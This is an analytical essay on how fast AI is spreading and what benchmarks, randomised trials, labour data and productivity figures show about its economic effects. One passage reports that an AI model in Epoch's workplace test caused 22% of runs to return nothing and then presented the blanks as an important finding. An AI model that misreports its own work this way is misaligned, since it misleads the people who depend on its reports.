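Survey figures support the claim that individuals took up AI quickly. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that 40% of American adults were using generative AI in August 2024, within two years of the first mass-market product. Personal computers had reached only 20% after three years. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that computers were expensive and that most people used AI infrequently. Narayanan estimates, in slides based on their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that people use AI for 0.5–3.5% of working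 hours and that this raises labour productivity by 0.125–0.875%. These figures imply that people got about 25% more done in the hours when they used it.

Both sides are right about what they measure. The survey found very fast early adoption but, at that time, little use at work. It is more than two years old, and models have improved greatly since.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts very rapid AI progress, makes the fullest case against slow diffusion. Scott Alexander, a doctor and writer, and his co-authors argue that Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the most cautious users, when the pace of adoption is set by the boldest. Hospitals may hesitate for years over an official sepsis tool, but a study found that 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Surveys found that AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year, and that 62% of programmers used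 AI for coding. Much of this use bypassed institutions, and some of it broke company policy. Alexander thinks this is possible because AI is so general, and in some ways so like a person, that people can consult it as they would a junior colleague.

This is a good reply to the claim that caution keeps AI out of important work, but a weaker one to the claim about reorganisation. A doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan may make fewer mistakes, but the hospital keeps the same departments, staff and number of beds. That resembles the first electric factories, where a motor turned the old shafts. Most of these percentages also count users without measuring how much work the tools do.

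Alexander and his co-authors object that time spent is a poor measure of importance. The average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon, and an official could choose a tariff rate in one session with a chatbot. They also think AI companies, governments and armed forces matter far more than other users. AI companies face little regulation and already know how to use their own models, so slow adoption elsewhere would do little to slow their research.

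Some writers argue that AI could help with its own deployment. Electric motors could not redesign a factory, train its workers or persuade a city council to change utility rules, but a capable enough AI system might do equivalent work, including writing the software that connects it to a firm's records. They suggest that superintelligent systems could even influence bureaucracies to cut red tape, though they accept that robots and factories present more obstacles. Some delays would remain even with perfect advice, because people have to agree to changes and some medical trials take as long as the illness they study.

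They also reject the idea that learning from use has a fixed speed. They see no reason why AI should always need decades of data when teenagers learn to drive in a few months, some of them passably after 10 or 20 hours. The comparison overstates how quickly teenagers learn, because they have already spent years learning how objects and other people move. Still, it shows that a driver can learn from far less driving than early self-driving systems needed, and Narayanan and Kapoor give no strong reason why AI could not become similarly efficient.

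Alexander and his co-authors do not expect a discontinuity either. They forecast that AI research will speed up continuously but very steeply, and they compare this to the face of Mount Everest, which has no breaks but is still impossible to ski down safely. If they are right, Narayanan's framework could fail without the sudden event he names as its exception. A better exception would depend on speed, for example on whether AI systems improve and deploy themselves much faster than organisations can adapt.

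A more general objection is that electricity may be the wrong reference class. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) calls AI far more unknowable than electricity or the internet. That is a reason to be less certain about the pace of change, but not by itself a reason to expect faster change. A more useful difference is that AI can do part of the work of its own adoption, which bears directly on the cause of the delay. On present evidence, electricity remains a reasonable guide to how firms reorganise, but a poor guide to how quickly individuals take up AI or AI companies use it in research.

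### Observations that would favour each side

The number of people who have tried AI cannot settle the dispute, because both sides accept that it grew quickly. Higher benchmark scores cannot settle it either, since Narayanan and Kapoor expect capability to improve faster than its effects. Weak productivity figures are ambiguous for the reasons behind the J-curve. Other observations would be more informative:

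| What to watch | More likely if AI spreads like electricity | More likely if AI spreads much faster |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of use | AI does a small share of work for years after most people have tried it | AI does a large share of work within a few years |
| Where gains appear | Mainly in new firms and old ones that have slowly reorganised | In many existing firms soon after adoption |
| High-stakes decisions | People keep checking most of them, and rules change slowly | Institutions hand over many of them soon after AI becomes reliable |
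| Effect of better models | Firms still need about as long to reorganise | Each generation of models shortens the next deployment |

The most important comparison is between how long firms take to reorganise around older and newer models, because it tests whether AI removes the bottleneck or only speeds up the work before it. Suppose a large insurer took five years to reorganise its claims department around the models of 2024. If similar insurers take five years with much better models, human and institutional limits probably set the pace. If they take one year, and AI systems did most of the redesign, the history of electricity is a poor guide to what comes next. A forecaster would have to compare similar firms, since late adopters can also save time by copying early ones.

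In 2025, Alexander and his co-authors expected AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within 2–10 years, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected transformative effects to take decades. The faster forecast will look much weaker if no such loop has begun by 2035. If AI has reorganised most large industries by then, few people will still find the comparison with electric motors helpful.

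## Tests and controlled trials on real work

Paid work rarely has an equivalent of Lean, which checks mathematical proofs, so software usually cannot confirm that a floor plan or a legal memo is good enough. Since 2025 several teams have given AI systems this kind of work and had professionals, or sometimes another AI, judge the results. Other researchers have run trials that randomly assign access to AI, to measure how using it affects people's work or study.

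### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) comes closest to testing AI in a real market. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI built it (Mazeika, Gatti et al., *Remote Labor Index*, 2025). They bought samples of past work from freelancers on Upwork for an average of $41 each, added some from other sources, and kept 240 projects in total. Each includes the client's brief, the files needed and the professional's finished work. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few very large projects raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

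An AI agent, a model that can operate software and work through many steps, receives the brief and the files. Human graders find the automation rate by comparing the agent's work with the professional's and deciding whether a reasonable client would accept it.

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports 94.4% agreement between graders, using a majority vote of three. Nearly every project failed in the early tests, which makes the high agreement less reassuring. Two graders who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time. The graders also use the professional's work as their reference, which could bias close decisions in the human's favour.

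When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent automated six of the 240 projects (2.5%). About 46% of the failures involved amateurish work and 36% incomplete work, such as truncated videos. The successes were mostly in audio editing, image generation, report writing and data retrieval.

In July 2026 Anthropic's Fable 5 completed 16.1% of the freelance projects on which it was graded. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that graders had scored only 218 projects before the US government restricted access to the model. If Fable 5 had failed all the remaining projects, its rate would have been 14.6%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* now gives 15.8%, or 38 projects. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%.

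The rise is too large to be luck. If the projects were a random sample of similar work, the 95% confidence interval would be about 1–5% for the first score and 12–21% for the latest. But the agents also got much better working conditions. The earliest agents had an hour and a budget of $30 for each project. By July, agents had up to 24 hours, a budget of $50 ($150 for Fable 5), more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised the work until the main agent had improved it.

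Better models probably account for much of the improvement. Opus 4.5 scored only 3.75%, even though the team had already extended the time limit and installed more software. Fable 5 scored nearly twice as high as Opus 4.8 in almost the same setup, though with three times the budget. Someone would have to run the old models under the new conditions to separate the effect of better models from the effect of the changed conditions.

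Such work is hard to grade. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was malformed. A grader had to open the model to notice. The Center for AI Safety tried to replace its human graders with an AI judge, which it adjusted to match the human scores for earlier models. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 a rate of 17.9%, almost three times the human figure, and gave Opus 4.8 more than double the human figure. It still ranked the models correctly, so an automated judge may be good enough for comparing models but not for estimating how much work they can do.

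The agents did not do worse on projects that had taken people longer. They could finish in minutes some coding or digital art that would take a person hours, but they failed to transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly. So the time a person needs may be a poor guide to how hard a task is for AI outside software, which matters for forecasts based on the length of tasks that AI can complete.

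### Professional tasks

OpenAI's GDPval and Mercor's APEX-Agents mostly test office work. Mercor is a recruitment company. Brand and Burnham (2026) compared both tests with the RLI in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, written for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress.

| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 240 | 1,320 | 480 |
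| Where they come from | Past freelance projects | Experts in 44 occupations wrote them | Bankers, consultants and corporate lawyers wrote them |
| Usual output | Design, video, audio, 3D models | Documents and spreadsheets | Text answers |
| Average time for a person | 29 hours | 7 hours | 2 hours |
| Files the AI receives | Only those it needs | Only those it needs | Many irrelevant ones as well |
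| Who grades | People, against a professional's work | People, against a professional's work | An AI, against a list of required facts |
| Top score in February 2026 | 4% | 74% | 30% |

In a typical GDPval task, the AI has to write a quote for a medical equipment maker's customer, using a price list and international standards that it has to look up. In APEX-Agents, the AI might have to decide whether a breach exposed data that is personal under European law, with the relevant documents mixed in with another client's files.

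GDPval scores rose quickly. According to Business Ghana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, won or tied against the professional on 13.7% of tasks. *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025) gives 70.9% for GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. The more expensive Pro version of GPT-5.2 reached the 74% in the table.

Graders only chose which of two pieces of work they preferred, or called a tie, so the 74% score does not mean that GPT-5.2 Pro could do 74% of the work in those 44 occupations. In the other 26% of cases, the AI's version could have been slightly less polished or disastrously wrong without changing the score, though the difference would matter a great deal to an employer.

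Task length does not explain the gaps between the three tests either. APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks, but its top score was less than half of GDPval's. The APEX-Agents team used language models to help make the tasks harder, and the AI has to work out which files matter. RLI projects often require graphical software that agents operate badly. Brand and Burnham also suspected that the agent setups for the RLI and APEX-Agents understated what the models could do. For example, they noted that APEX-Agents gave models 79 tools, many of which only wrapped standard Python tools that the models could probably have used better directly.

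Test designers can also aim for low scores. In November 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis released a benchmark of work in fields such as chip design, law and biology, where it expects advanced AI to earn the most. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) presents the best model's score of 12% as proof that the test is hard enough for the newest systems. The benchmark contains different work from GDPval, so the 12% is not a fall from GDPval's 74%.

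### What the tests leave out

In all three tests that Brand and Burnham reviewed, the AI gets one fixed set of instructions and is graded on its output. Clients and managers often discover what they want only after seeing a draft, so much of a professional's skill lies in asking questions and responding to changed instructions. Scale Labs excludes from the RLI any projects that need direct contact with a client, such as tutoring and customer service.

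The tasks also lack a wider business context. An account manager who prepares a quote may know that the customer complained last month, or that the company wants to stop selling the product. APEX-Agents includes clutter, but nothing outside the task affects what counts as a good answer. All three teams also removed private information from the files, which may have simplified them.

Brand and Burnham therefore expect that AI with near-perfect scores on these tests would change how people work without replacing the workers. People would spend less time producing things and more time planning, delegating and checking, much as programmers have begun to do. This seems right for jobs that consist largely of what the tests omit. But some freelance jobs involve little more than receiving a brief and delivering the work, and AI with a perfect RLI score would directly threaten those.

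Epoch has since tried to include more of the missing context by testing AI on Epoch's own work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe how six models attempted 11 tasks, such as designing a chart, drafting a short research article and planning an experiment. Each model had its own workspace and Google account and roughly the information a new employee would get. It had one attempt and no human help.

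The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) stresses that this is still a failure, because a manager would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these blanks as an important finding about the models it was studying. The write-up would have misled anyone who trusted it, so a reviewer could not simply add the missing 35% of requirements.

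The test has its own bias, though. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing such tasks is a sensible way to keep a test difficult, but it hides progress, because if a team drops every task that AI masters, AI will always appear to fail the rest. The 11 tasks also come from a single small organisation. In November Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard for an employee.

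### Developers who thought they were faster

Most people who use AI at work use it for part of a task, according to polling cited in Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer*. Tests of AI working alone cannot show whether this makes them more productive, but a randomised trial can, because randomly choosing which work is done with AI makes it similar in other respects to the work done without it.

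*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known trial of this kind. METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked for years on large open-source projects. The programmers listed 246 tasks that they needed to do anyway, such as fixing bugs, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. When they could, most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Anthropic's Claude models of the time.

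The programmers took 19% longer with AI than without it. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

The developers knew their code extremely well and had high standards, so they gained little from the AI's suggestions and spent time checking and correcting them. In a smaller follow-up, METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 such tasks alone. Its code passed the projects' automatic tests 38% of the time, but none of it was ready to use without further work.

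With only 16 programmers, the size of the slowdown is uncertain, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 39%. The result is also weak evidence about beginners, unfamiliar code or newer models. The programmers' error in estimating their own speed matters more broadly because many surveys ask people how much time AI saves them, and these skilled people got even the direction wrong after doing the tasks.

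METR began a larger trial in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Programmers who had taken part in the first trial now finished tasks about 18% faster with AI, and new recruits about 4% faster. Both confidence intervals included zero. METR considered the figures unreliable and thought the true benefit was probably larger, because 30% to 50% of the programmers had held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI.

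That kind of selection can hide a large benefit. Suppose a programmer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest. Using AI throughout would save 25% of the programmer's time. If the programmer keeps the five tasks that AI speeds up out of the trial, the trial will find no saving. Timing the work also became difficult once programmers could leave several agents running while they did something else. As AI becomes more useful, the results of trials like the first one will matter more, but the trials will be harder to run because fewer people will agree to work without AI.

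### AI tutors

Schools and universities are better places for such trials because many students still learn without AI. Three trials reported in 2026 had very different results.

*Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (Google DeepMind, 2026) reports a test of a tutor based on the company's Gemini model. After eight weeks in which teachers led its use, maths scores were 0.26 standard deviations higher. A gain of that size would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. It was also more than a year of typical progress, partly because students there usually gain little in a year. Stronger students benefited most, so the tutor may have widened the gap between stronger and weaker students.

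Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, studied 18 middle schools in Tennessee that used Khan Academy, an online teaching service, with an AI tutor. Gains were small and resembled those from Khan Academy without the tutor, which students seldom used. If a tutor has no effect on students who ignore it, then

average effect of offering it = share who use it × average effect on users.

If a tutor raises its users' scores by 0.30 standard deviations but only one student in ten uses it, the average across all students rises by 0.03. The Tennessee trial is therefore good evidence of what happens when a school provides a tutor and leaves students to decide whether to use it, though weak evidence of how well the tutor teaches. Edison's educational films had a similar problem a century earlier, when schools rather than students failed to take them up.

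*The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle to about the 36th percentile. The study compared sections of the same course across 30 instructors at an American university. Students may have let the tutor do work they would have learned from, but the difference in grades alone cannot show this. Grades also depend on how instructors mark, so they are a less consistent measure than a common test.

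These trials do not contradict one another. Their students, subjects, tutors and measures all differed, so nobody can tell from the three averages which difference mattered. The teacher's role is a plausible candidate, since teachers led the sessions in Sierra Leone and few students in Tennessee used the tutor unless required to. A trial that randomly assigned the same tutor with and without a teacher's guidance would test this directly. No single trial here is a sound basis for forecasting the future of education. They also lasted months at most, and an effect on this year's exam may be a poor guide to what people will know or value after a childhood with AI tutors.

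The measured effects could be outdated within a year, because a better AI tutor might explain more clearly or refuse to give away answers. Findings about behaviour may last longer, because a bored thirteen-year-old may still not open a better tutor, and programmers may still misjudge how much time a faster coding assistant saves them.

### Why scores make poor forecasts

The RLI's automation rate counts only work that a client would accept, not work that falls just short, so, like other all-or-nothing scores, it can stay near zero for a while and then jump. The 2.5% rate therefore did not show that AI would do little freelance work for many years, though a reader in late 2025 could easily have taken it that way.

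The economic effect can be more abrupt still. Suppose a client can hire a freelancer for $200, or first spend $60 on an AI attempt and the time to check it, and hire the freelancer only if the attempt fails. If the AI succeeds with probability p, trying it first is cheaper on average when

60 + (1 − p) × 200 < 200,

which means when p is above 30%. At the latest rate of 15.8%, the client would pay about $228 on average and would do better to ignore the AI. At 40% the average would be $180. A client who knows which jobs AI does well, such as separating vocals from music, can profit from it much sooner. Mazeika and colleagues propose a measure of the savings from using the cheapest successful method for each project, but it counts failed attempts as free and leaves out the cost of checking, so it would overstate what a real client saves.

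The best automation rate rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in about nine months, but this rise is easy to misread because there are several simple ways to extend the trend.

| Assumption about each further nine months | Rate in April 2027 | Rate reaches 90% |
|---|---|---|
| The rate rises by another 13.3 percentage points | 29% | Autumn 2030 |
| The odds of success multiply by 7.3 again | 58% | Around the end of 2027 |
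| The rate multiplies by 6.3 again | 100% | Spring 2027 |

All three assumptions fit the two scores, but the dates they imply differ by more than three years. The second is the most natural for a percentage because it slows down near 100%, but it may still be wrong. The projects AI has already mastered were presumably the easier ones, and part of the rise came from longer time limits and bigger budgets, which a team cannot keep increasing at the same rate. But Anthropic has released two newer versions of Fable since the one that scored 15.8%, so the best current score may already be considerably higher.

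Outdated figures are easy to come across. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page still describes scores as in the "low single-digit percentages". A forecast of automation needs the date, model and budget for each score, and preferably scores from several models tested under the same conditions.

Giving probabilities for particular tasks also helps. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, did this in *how close is ai to taking my job*, after AI had failed every task he gave it from his own job. He gave AI a 10% chance of being able to move a finished article onto Epoch's websites by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance by mid-2028, counting a task as done only if he would want to use the result. He wrote that he did not expect to lose his job by early 2029, since a forecast that AI will do certain tasks leaves open what his employer will then ask him to do.

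Even an automation rate of 100% on freelance work would show only that AI could do a fixed set of jobs that clients had once paid people for. Clients' requests are already changing, and OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* reports new combinations of skills, larger budgets and more hours in AI-related projects on Upwork.

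## What has changed in work, output and culture since 2022

Measuring what people have done with AI requires records of hiring, output and habits, because tests only measure how well it does a task. Most researchers measure changes from November 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT, four months before Microsoft researchers published "Sparks of AGI". Since ChatGPT's launch, some employers have hired fewer young people for jobs that AI can partly do. Total employment has held up, productivity growth has stayed within its recent range, and the effects on culture vary widely by field.

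### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence on jobs comes from the American payroll company ADP. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of ADP's client firms. It sorted occupations into five groups by exposure, an estimate of how far language models could take over an occupation's tasks. Software developers and customer service staff rank high, and nursing aides rank low.

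They then compared people aged 22 to 25 in the two most exposed groups with people of the same age in the other three. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment fell by about 11% in the exposed jobs and grew by about 10% in the rest. For every 100 young people in exposed jobs at the start, there were about 89 at the end, roughly 19% fewer than the 110 there would have been if those jobs had grown as fast as the rest.

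Experienced workers show no such gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%, compared with about 6% for the whole sample. Employers mainly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. Base pay differed little between more and less exposed jobs, though the data leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed work.

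The November 2025 version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) gave a relative decline of 16%. The rise from 16% to 19% does not show a trend, because the 16% came from a statistical model that removed shocks to a whole firm, such as a loss of funding, while the 19% is a plain comparison of headcounts. By the plain measure, the shortfall was already 15% in July 2025, so it grew by about 15 points in the first 32 months and about four in the next 11. That is about the same pace or slightly slower, although AI systems improved a great deal in that last year.

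### How much of the gap AI explains

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and do not claim to have isolated AI's effect, but some details point to AI. Young people's employment fell in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to AI, but showed no clear pattern in those where people mostly work alongside it. The researchers classified the occupations using records of what people ask Anthropic's Claude. Young people's employment also fell most sharply in the states that use Claude most.

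Young people's employment growth differed by 18 percentage points between the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI. Rising interest rates and remote work explained little of this gap. Adjusting for interest rates left it unchanged, and adjusting for remote work narrowed it only to 15–17 points.

Education is harder to dismiss as an explanation. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues accounted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap halved to 9 points. In a second sample, of firms they could follow only from 2021, it shrank from 19 points to 6, and the remaining gap could be due to chance. If graduates have struggled for reasons unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, the smaller figures are closer to AI's effect. But if AI is especially good at the written, standardised knowledge that colleges teach, removing the effect of education also removes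 part of the effect of AI.

The pandemic is another complication. Exposed jobs for young people made an unusual gain of 13 points on the least exposed in 2020, and have since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that loss reversed the 2020 gain, while the other 17 came after November 2022 and left exposed jobs well below their position before the boom. The 2025 version reported that exposure did not meaningfully predict young people's employment before language models spread, so the revision weakens the case somewhat.

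ADP's clients may also be unusual. They include few very small firms, and the fixed sample contains only firms that survived. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was just 2 points from 2022 to 2024, compared with 13 at ADP's clients. The sources disagree on education, health and public administration, where exposed jobs for young people grew faster than others in the government survey. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its answers may explain part of this disagreement. In professional, information and financial services, the two independent sources both show a gap of more than 20 points. The 19% is therefore better evidence about offices in these three industries, and should not be applied to the whole country.

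The data for July, a month after the study ends, look much the same. Richardson's *Canaries Dashboard* for ADP shows that employment rose 0.1% from a year earlier in highly exposed occupations and 1.1% in the least exposed ones.

### Firms that adopted AI

A ranking of occupations by exposure does not show which employers use AI. Other researchers have therefore compared firms, but firms that adopt a new technology early tend to differ from other firms even before they adopt it.

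Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, found that early adopters of GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, had larger and more technical workforces and were already hiring more before Copilot came out. To separate Copilot's effect from these existing differences, they used the fixed cycles on which firms review their software purchases. A firm whose review happened to come soon after the launch had an early chance to adopt Copilot, whatever its hiring plans. Their data cover 5,414 multinational firms, which employ 38% of American programmers.

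Firms that adopted Copilot because of a review were hiring 29% fewer technical staff per quarter a year later. The slowdown was mostly in the junior roles that involve the most coding, and demand shifted towards experienced people and jobs that combine coding with design. Raymond and Dillon found no effect on departures or the total number of technical staff. Dillon works for Microsoft, which sells Copilot.

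Hiring can fall by 29% without noticeably changing the number of staff at first. Suppose a firm has 1,000 technical staff and usually hires 30 a quarter. A 29% cut means about nine fewer hires a quarter, or about 35 over a year, which is 3.5% of the staff. A difference that small is easy to miss when staff numbers vary for many other reasons, but it would become obvious if the cut lasted five years.

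In *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026) looked beyond the United States, using 1.25 billion job adverts and 154 million employment records from 41 countries. They counted a company as an adopter if its adverts involved using generative AI. They compared adopters' foreign affiliates with similar affiliates of other companies, presumably because a head office's decision to adopt has little to do with the job market where an affiliate hires.

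The junior share of the workforce fell at the affiliates of adopters, mainly because senior employment grew. Total employment may also have grown slightly. For example, an office with 40 junior and 60 senior staff has a junior share of 40%. If it hires ten more senior people and keeps every junior, the share drops to 36%. If it instead loses nine juniors and hires nobody, the share drops to 34%. The junior share falls by a similar amount in both cases, but a new graduate's prospects are very different.

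Chandar also worked on the payroll study, in which the number of young people in exposed jobs did fall. Both results can be right, because the payroll study compares occupations in the United States by age and the other compares companies in many countries by seniority. Together they are fairly good evidence that AI changes the balance between junior and senior staff, but much weaker evidence that it reduces the number of junior jobs everywhere.

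Hiring had also started to slow before ChatGPT existed. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), a literature review, cites Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet's finding that job adverts for both junior and senior roles in highly exposed occupations peaked in spring 2022 and have since declined roughly in parallel. That looks more like a general slump in office hiring than AI replacing beginners, though adverts don't show whom employers hired.

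### The whole labour market

The Budget Lab at Yale University looks for AI's effects on the entire workforce. Its analysis of 14 October 2026 found no link between its measures of AI use and either employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). It also found no clear sign that changes in the mix of occupations had followed AI's arrival. The lab's first report, in 2025, reached a similar conclusion about the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch. Its researchers explain in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* that large-scale automation should have reduced the share of people in the most vulnerable jobs, but they found no such decline.

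This does not contradict the payroll study, whose own first finding is that there has been no widespread loss of jobs. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and about 57% of them held exposed jobs in 2022. If employment in those jobs is 19% lower than it would have been, the missing jobs amount to at most

0.10 × 0.57 × 0.19 ≈ 0.011,

or about 1% of all jobs in the sample. A measure of the whole workforce could easily miss that, especially as some of these young people will have found other work.

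The Burning Glass Institute, which studies careers and skills, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, give a much larger number. They extended the growth of American white-collar employment from 2005 to 2019 and found that the country now has 1.5 million fewer such jobs than that trend implies (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). They attribute the gap to employers not hiring these workers in the first place.

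White-collar employment stands at about 31.9 million, 1.5 million below the projected 33.4 million. About 700,000 of that shortfall is an actual fall in employment since April 2023, a period in which the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The remainder is jobs that would exist if white-collar employment had kept growing at its earlier rate. If growth after 2019 would have been about two thirds of a percentage point a year slower anyway, the whole shortfall disappears.

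The researchers name higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes. The 1.5 million figure is therefore a poor estimate of how many jobs have been lost to AI, though it is a reasonable one of how far office employment has departed from its old trend. The researchers also found that in industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job adverts was 3–8% below its 2021–26 average, while it barely changed across the wider economy. That difference is small, but it matches the payroll and Copilot studies.

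### Call centres

Customer service is one of the first places where an effect on total employment should appear, because chatbots can do a large part of the job. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, puts the number of call centre workers worldwide 5.3% below its peak of December 2023. The workforce data firm has 70 quarterly readings going back to 2009. Only the last eight were lower than a year earlier, and the latest fall was the steepest.

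In middle-income countries, call centre employment moved in step with other office and administrative work until ChatGPT came out. Since then it has stalled or fallen while other office work has kept growing. A general slump would have affected both, so the comparison strengthens the case that AI is responsible. But the decline began in rich countries, where companies have other ways to cut call centre staff, such as self-service websites.

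Of the workers in middle-income countries who leave for another job, half go into other customer service, sales or office work, usually for less pay. Only 10.8% move into technical support, software or similar fields, where median pay is 7–13% higher.

Yet the Philippines, one of the world's main centres for this work, is still adding jobs. Ayeng (2026), in *AI remains helpful to contact centers*, reports an industry association's count of 1.68 million full-time employees, and rising. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) puts the country's wider outsourcing industry at about 1.9 million people in 2025 and describes it as still expanding. The association has an interest in reporting growth, and its total includes business services other than answering calls. But its figures could be correct even if the global total is falling. A company trying to save money may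 use a chatbot for simple questions and move the harder ones from the United States to the Philippines. If so, Philippine growth may last only until chatbots can handle the harder questions too.

### Why the studies disagree

Most of the disagreement comes from what each group of researchers chose to compare.

| Study | What it compares | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Young people in more and less exposed occupations | Exposed jobs differ in other ways, such as education |
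| Raymond and Dillon | Firms that did and did not adopt Copilot because of a software review | It covers one product and technical staff only |
| Chandar and Klein Teeselink | Foreign affiliates of companies that did and did not adopt AI | Job adverts are an imperfect sign of adoption |
| Yale Budget Lab | Occupations across the whole workforce | A large effect on a small group hardly changes the result |
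| Burning Glass Institute | White-collar jobs today and on their 2005–19 path | It includes the effect of everything else since 2019 |
| Revelio Labs | Call centres and other office work in the same countries | Call centres may have changed for other reasons |

Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) points out that firms may change their hiring plans before they install any AI, because they expect to need fewer people. A study of exposed occupations would count the resulting cuts as an effect of AI, but a study that measures effects only from the date a firm adopts AI would treat them as part of the baseline. If employers cut junior hiring because they believed Sparks-style claims, the fall in hiring would be evidence of the claims' influence, and only later evidence could show whether AI did the work.

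### Output, productivity and labour's share

American output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, or about 1.1% over the three months. The government's first estimate was lower. Axios, in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (November 2026), attributes the upward revision to consumer spending and to business investment fuelled by the AI build-out.

Building data centres and using AI add to growth in different ways. Suppose companies spend $600 billion on data centres this year, up from $400 billion last year, and import half of what the extra $200 billion buys. In a $30 trillion economy, the extra spending adds $100 billion to domestic output, or about 0.3% of growth. If they spend $600 billion again next year, that spending adds nothing to growth because it is no higher than the year before. The initial rise in output would happen even if nobody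 ever found a good use for the machines. Using AI adds to growth by letting people produce more in an hour, and that gain lasts after construction ends.

Output per hour is therefore the better measure of use. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (November 2026), reports that it grew 2.1% over the previous year, a rate at the low end of the range for the past two years. This figure covers a year, while the 4.3% is one quarter's growth at an annual rate, so the difference between them does not measure the contribution of data centres. But if AI had already transformed most work, productivity growth should have risen above its recent range, and it has not. This does not rule out an effect from AI, partly because of the J-curve, in which reorganisation lowers measured productivity before raising it.

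Some industries may be ahead of the average. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) reports an argument by Gad Levanon, the Burning Glass Institute's chief economist, that a core of white-collar industries has been the main source of a national surge in productivity. These industries produce more than 40% of American output with 20% of the workers. Between November 2022 and early 2026, their employment fell by 1.9% while their output kept growing. They are large enough to have such an effect, since a 1% rise in their output with the same staff would raise national output by about 0.4%. But the pattern could have causes other than AI. For example, a firm that hired too many people in 2021 and then let some leave would also show rising output per worker.

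US workers are getting a smaller share of the country's income. Employee pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to the International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (December 2026). If the rest of the year is similar, 2026 will be the first year since records began in 1929 that this share has been below half.

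If AI were replacing labour on a large scale, labour's share of income would probably fall. But that share can also fall while pay rises. Suppose workers get $50 of a total income of $100. If profits rise by $2 and pay by 50 cents, workers are 1% better off, but their share drops to 49.3%. Chipmakers' profits from the AI boom could have this effect before AI replaces anyone. Gross income also includes an allowance for equipment that wears out, and AI chips lose their value quickly, so the building boom probably lowers labour's share a little. The 49.6% figure alone isn't enough to work out how much each of these causes contributed to the decline, but it does show that workers have not so far received most of the gains from the boom.

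### Music

AI has changed music production much more than what people listen to. The streaming service Deezer reports in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (October 2026) that it receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. These tracks make up only 1–3% of streams.

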